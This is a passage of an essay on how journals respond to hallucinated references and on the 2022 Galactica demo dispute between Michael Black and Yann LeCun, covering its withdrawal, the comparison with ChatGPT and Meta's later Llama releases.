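Journals' responses have varied more. In May 2026 Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors and usually rejects them if the problem is more than minor. PLOS was still exploring systematic screening. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and is for the author's institution to judge. Publishers had taken no action on over 98 percent of the affected papers in Topaz's audit by February 2026.

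Editors and researchers disagree about what that action should be. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly so that authors check their citations more carefully. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fake references and correct the rest. His approach is more proportionate to the harm, but editors would have to judge the role of each reference, whereas the stricter rule requires only proof that a cited work does not exist.

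The essay's question about plagiarism also remains open. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) presents a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence that discusses how to define and police plagiarism.

Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv uses a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers. Many suspicious references turn out to be formatting errors, so someone still has to check each case before arXiv bans an author.

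## Whether Galactica was dangerous, and who was responsible for its withdrawal

Black warned specifically of a danger to science. He ended his thread by calling Galactica "potentially distorting and dangerous for science", as quoted by Amit Raja Naik in an August 2024 Analytics India Magazine newsletter. Other critics made larger claims. According to The Decoder (2022), Gary Marcus warned of a tipping point in the spread of misinformation. Yann LeCun often answered all the critics at once, and some of his replies fit Marcus's claims better than Black's.

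### The model, the demo and the promotion

The danger could have come from the model, the public demo, or the way Meta promoted Galactica. If the model was dangerous, Meta should have withheld the weights. If the demo was dangerous, taking it down would help even though researchers kept the weights. If the promotion was dangerous, Meta could have left the demo online and described Galactica more modestly.

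Black's statements mainly support the case against the demo and the promotion. He cautioned against the hype in 2022, and in 2024 he approved of Meta's decision to leave the weights with researchers. That approval is in some tension with his earlier prediction that generated text would enter the literature through submitted papers, since researchers submit those papers. But people who download and set up a model probably know it is an experiment, which visitors to a Meta website may not realize.

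Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, explained in a 2024 interview with Nathan Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that one of the demo's settings also made its citations worse. The team had raised the temperature to 0.7 to get better prose. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, which it always picks at zero. Suppose that at some point in a title the model gives one word a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, it would pick the less likely word about 12 percent of the time, and it would make ten such choices without ever picking the less likely word only about 27 percent of the time. A less likely word does little harm in ordinary prose, where many wordings work, but in a title it can turn a real paper into a nonexistent one.

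A lower temperature would not have eliminated false references, since the most likely title can also be false, and Taylor gave no figures for how much difference it would make. Still, Black tested Galactica at a setting Meta had chosen for the demo, which favoured fluent text over correct references.

### LeCun's defence of the demo

The Decoder reports that LeCun compared Galactica to driver assistance in a car, saying it was a convenience for authors and did not replace scientific work or thinking. In comments under Andrew Gelman's blog post about him, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, LeCun called it a "super predictive keyboard" that would suggest what an author was likely to type next, including formulas and references.

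The team did have this use in mind. Taylor told Lambert that they had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to make Galactica a writing assistant there. The demo, however, wrote whole articles. The comparison with a car is also weak in one respect, because a driver watching the road can see the car drift out of its lane, but an author can't tell that a reference is invented until they search for the paper.

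LeCun also argued that earlier fears about the misuse of language models had largely not come true, as Andrew Ng reports in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. The Decoder noted that models as powerful as GPT-3 were already available as open source and that no flood of fake news seemed to have followed. In November 2022 this was reasonable evidence against the larger predictions. However, OpenAI had released GPT-3 in stages and used many methods to limit misuse, so its caution may partly explain why there was so little. Black's scenario could also occur without any misuse if an author was careless.

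LeCun's comparison with kitchen knives also doesn't address Black's criticism. LeCun complained that critics had asked Galactica for texts on the benefits of antisemitism or on eating crushed glass and then declared it a threat to society, which he likened to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Gelman replied that these were legitimate tests, since LeCun himself had said the demo was online so that people could find weaknesses. Black, however, had asked about his own research field, which was what Galactica was for.

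According to The Algorithmic Bridge, LeCun told Ernest Davis that Galactica was not intended for the "quick trials" people were sharing on Twitter. Davis replied that the home page invited visitors to submit titles, which is a good answer to the charge that the trials were unfair. LeCun's better point was that people tend to post the worst or funniest failures, and a collection of these cannot show how often Galactica failed. LeCun also complained that most of the critics had never tried Galactica, but Black had tried it.

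Galactica printed a warning on every output, but Black thought it insufficient because the text would reach readers without it. The Signpost (2022), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, noted that the website put a caveat at the bottom of a long explanation of how good Galactica was. The warning also conflicted with LeCun's launch tweet, which gave visitors who believed it little reason to check Galactica's references. If they believed the warning instead, they had little reason to ask for references at all.

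### Andrew Ng's middle position

Ng published his letter the week after the launch and expected it to offend both sides. He found the research impressive and supported the researchers. But he wished Meta had assessed the likely benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through limited-access trials in which outsiders could test whether Galactica was useful. He saw both exciting uses and a risk of large-scale fakery, and said he did not know whether such tools would do more good than harm.

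Black's view of the release was similar, but he had already concluded that Galactica was not even a helpful writing tool. Ng also asked for less vitriol towards the researchers, who he believed were doing their best, and praised them for responding quickly to the criticism.

Ng attributed part of the reaction to distrust of Meta. Stability AI had faced little criticism for releasing Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, with few safeguards. Ng did not think the difference in treatment was necessarily unfair. He thought the public can reasonably hold a large company to a higher standard, because a company's record matters and a large company can get far more people to use a new product.

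### Why the demo came down

LeCun at first blamed the critics. After the demo closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and asked whether they were happy. He also linked approvingly to a post accusing Marcus of abusing the model and getting a useful demo removed. Gelman objected that Meta, one of the biggest companies in the world, had itself decided to take the demo down.

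In comments on Gelman's post, LeCun wrote that the people who built Galactica were so distressed by the reaction that they decided to take the demo down. He said that neither Meta's public relations and marketing staff nor the managers of its AI research lab had made the decision.

A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, gave a different reason, telling VentureBeat (2023) that Meta took the demo down to avoid misleading people into using it. The team could have been both distressed and worried about misleading people. But Taylor told Lambert that he was not sure he could talk about the withdrawal and that the true reasons would shock people, so there may be other reasons.

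Pineau and Taylor both later acknowledged mistakes in the launch. Pineau said Meta had "probably misjudged" people's expectations. She described Galactica as a research project with a low-key release, and said people had suddenly expected a product that would write their papers. Her account leaves out LeCun's launch tweet, which had helped create that expectation. Taylor also told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind, starting with Overleaf.

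Taylor was more self-critical. In the statement that Willison (2023) posted, he wrote that Galactica had a team of eight, about a tenth the size of other language model teams. He said they were overstretched, "lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model without checks. They knew what critics might say but lost sight of it under the workload. They had released the demo partly to learn what scientists would ask, because real queries are useful for further training. Taylor wrote that journalists asked about things outside Galactica's domain, but that the team should have known better.

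Taylor also told Lambert that the team had rushed because language models were not yet a priority at Meta and it wanted to be first, ahead of much larger groups such as OpenAI's. The team suspected that the public might not be ready for the demo, especially with Meta's name on it, but hoped it would help them catch up quickly. Taylor said they had probably taken far more risk than they should have, though he still considered the criticism overblown. His account fits Marcus's view, reported in Futurism's *Language Moron*, that the withdrawal was practically an admission that Meta had released Galactica too early.

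### The exchange of August 2024

Black and LeCun argued about Galactica again on X, formerly Twitter, in August 2024. Naik quotes both men, though the order of some of the posts is unclear. LeCun blamed Black, Marcus and the software engineer Grady Booch for killing a tool meant to help researchers. Booch had called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale". LeCun said the critics' predictions had failed and that language models had not hurt the scientific publication system, "let alone destroyed" it, and if anything had helped.

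Black replied that his criticism had been genuine and that "the truth is that *YOU* killed it, not me". He quoted LeCun's launch tweet and called it a big claim. Black thought Meta had been right to take the demo down because Galactica had not lived up to that claim.

LeCun insisted that the negative reaction from scientists had shut Galactica down and that, put simply, Black had killed it. He also asked Black whether the demo would have made the world a better place.

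Black expected LeCun to say that Galactica was only a demo, not a product. He asked whether the public could tell the difference when the model came from Meta, had a slick website and was "heavily hyped". He argued that Meta should have been more careful because it was not a university and its releases attracted attention far beyond academia. He thought leaving the weights available was a good decision because people could then see Galactica as a research prototype instead of a Meta product.

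Naik reports that Black used language models in his own research, wanted more research on them, and appreciated what LeCun and Meta had done for open-source AI.

Black and LeCun were each partly right about what caused the withdrawal. Without the criticism, the demo would probably have stayed online longer. But the critics had no power to close it, and by LeCun's account the Galactica team chose to do so. Meta could have kept it online with better warnings and more modest claims. LeCun's defence of scientific publishing also looks weaker now than it did in August 2024, because fabricated references have risen steeply since then. Black had predicted that the scientific literature would be distorted, which is much less severe than its destruction.

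LeCun could fairly blame the critics for the loss of Galactica Instruct, a version that would follow an author's instructions in Overleaf. An author could ask it to swap two columns in a table, or to find a paper on a topic and insert the reference. Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher who worked on Galactica and was developing the Instruct version, says in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that he had tested it and thought it worked very well, but that Meta never released it because of the backlash. He gave no error rate, so it is hard to tell whether authors could have trusted its references.

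In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus argues that LeCun began to criticise language models sharply in public only after Galactica had failed and ChatGPT had overtaken Meta. LeCun has since said that these models are useful but are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. This view is compatible with his defence of Galactica, because a writing aid does not need human-level intelligence.

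### The comparison with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after the Galactica demo closed. ChatGPT also made things up and sounded confident, yet within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, VentureBeat reports.

One difference between Galactica and ChatGPT was what the companies promised. Both companies warned about errors, and OpenAI said in its announcement that plausible but wrong answers were challenging to fix. But Meta offered Galactica as a tool for organising scientific knowledge, where an invented fact defeats the purpose, while people could enjoy a poem or a story from ChatGPT without needing it to be true.

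ChatGPT was also easier to use. Lambert recalled that Galactica could write a good poem about a sad goldfish, but only if the user formatted the request as a heading. Scialom noted that Galactica had no training on human feedback and no instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative,'* (Carpenter, 2023) credits ChatGPT with reaching a certain threshold of reliability despite its faults. LeCun called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" but conceded that it was well put together.

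Taylor agreed that the chat format mattered, but doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica. He said that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that a company with a better reputation was always more likely to start the language model boom. Meta had also received bad press that summer for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot whose answers were sometimes offensive or conspiratorial. Ng had pointed to distrust of Meta before ChatGPT came out, so this explanation is more than an excuse made in hindsight.

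Black could still be right despite ChatGPT's popularity, because millions of people can like a tool that invents references. He also applied the same standard to ChatGPT, finding a false attribution in it the day after its release. But the comparison with ChatGPT does undermine the idea that closing the Galactica demo could protect science for long. The Decoder had warned on 18 November that researchers might turn to general language models that were even less accurate. Pineau later said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, though she gave no figures.

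### What Meta changed with Llama

Meta released Llama, its next major language model, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to fill out a form to get access. When someone asked why, LeCun answered that Meta had made Galactica available to everyone, and people had responded with vitriol and said it would "destroy the fabric of society". This was similar to the limited access Ng had recommended, but the reason LeCun gave was the hostility Meta had faced, not any harm Llama might do. The restriction failed a week after the release, when someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

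Galactica affected how Meta released its models, but ChatGPT probably had more effect on how much Meta invested in them. Scialom said that after ChatGPT came out, Meta's leaders wanted a competitor as soon as possible. According to Windows Central, Mark Zuckerberg asked LeCun to develop a language model for Meta, and LeCun agreed on condition that it be open source and free. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which companies could use commercially.

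Some of the work on Galactica carried over to Llama 2. Latent Space's interview with Scialom, who went on to lead Llama 2, describes Galactica Instruct as the first project at Meta to collect human annotations for training on human feedback. His team later used this kind of training to make Llama 2 follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Pineau said that Meta had also learned to publish a responsible use guide, which Galactica had lacked, and that she would now manage such a release more carefully. A guide can help people who run a model, but it has the same limit Black saw in the warning label.
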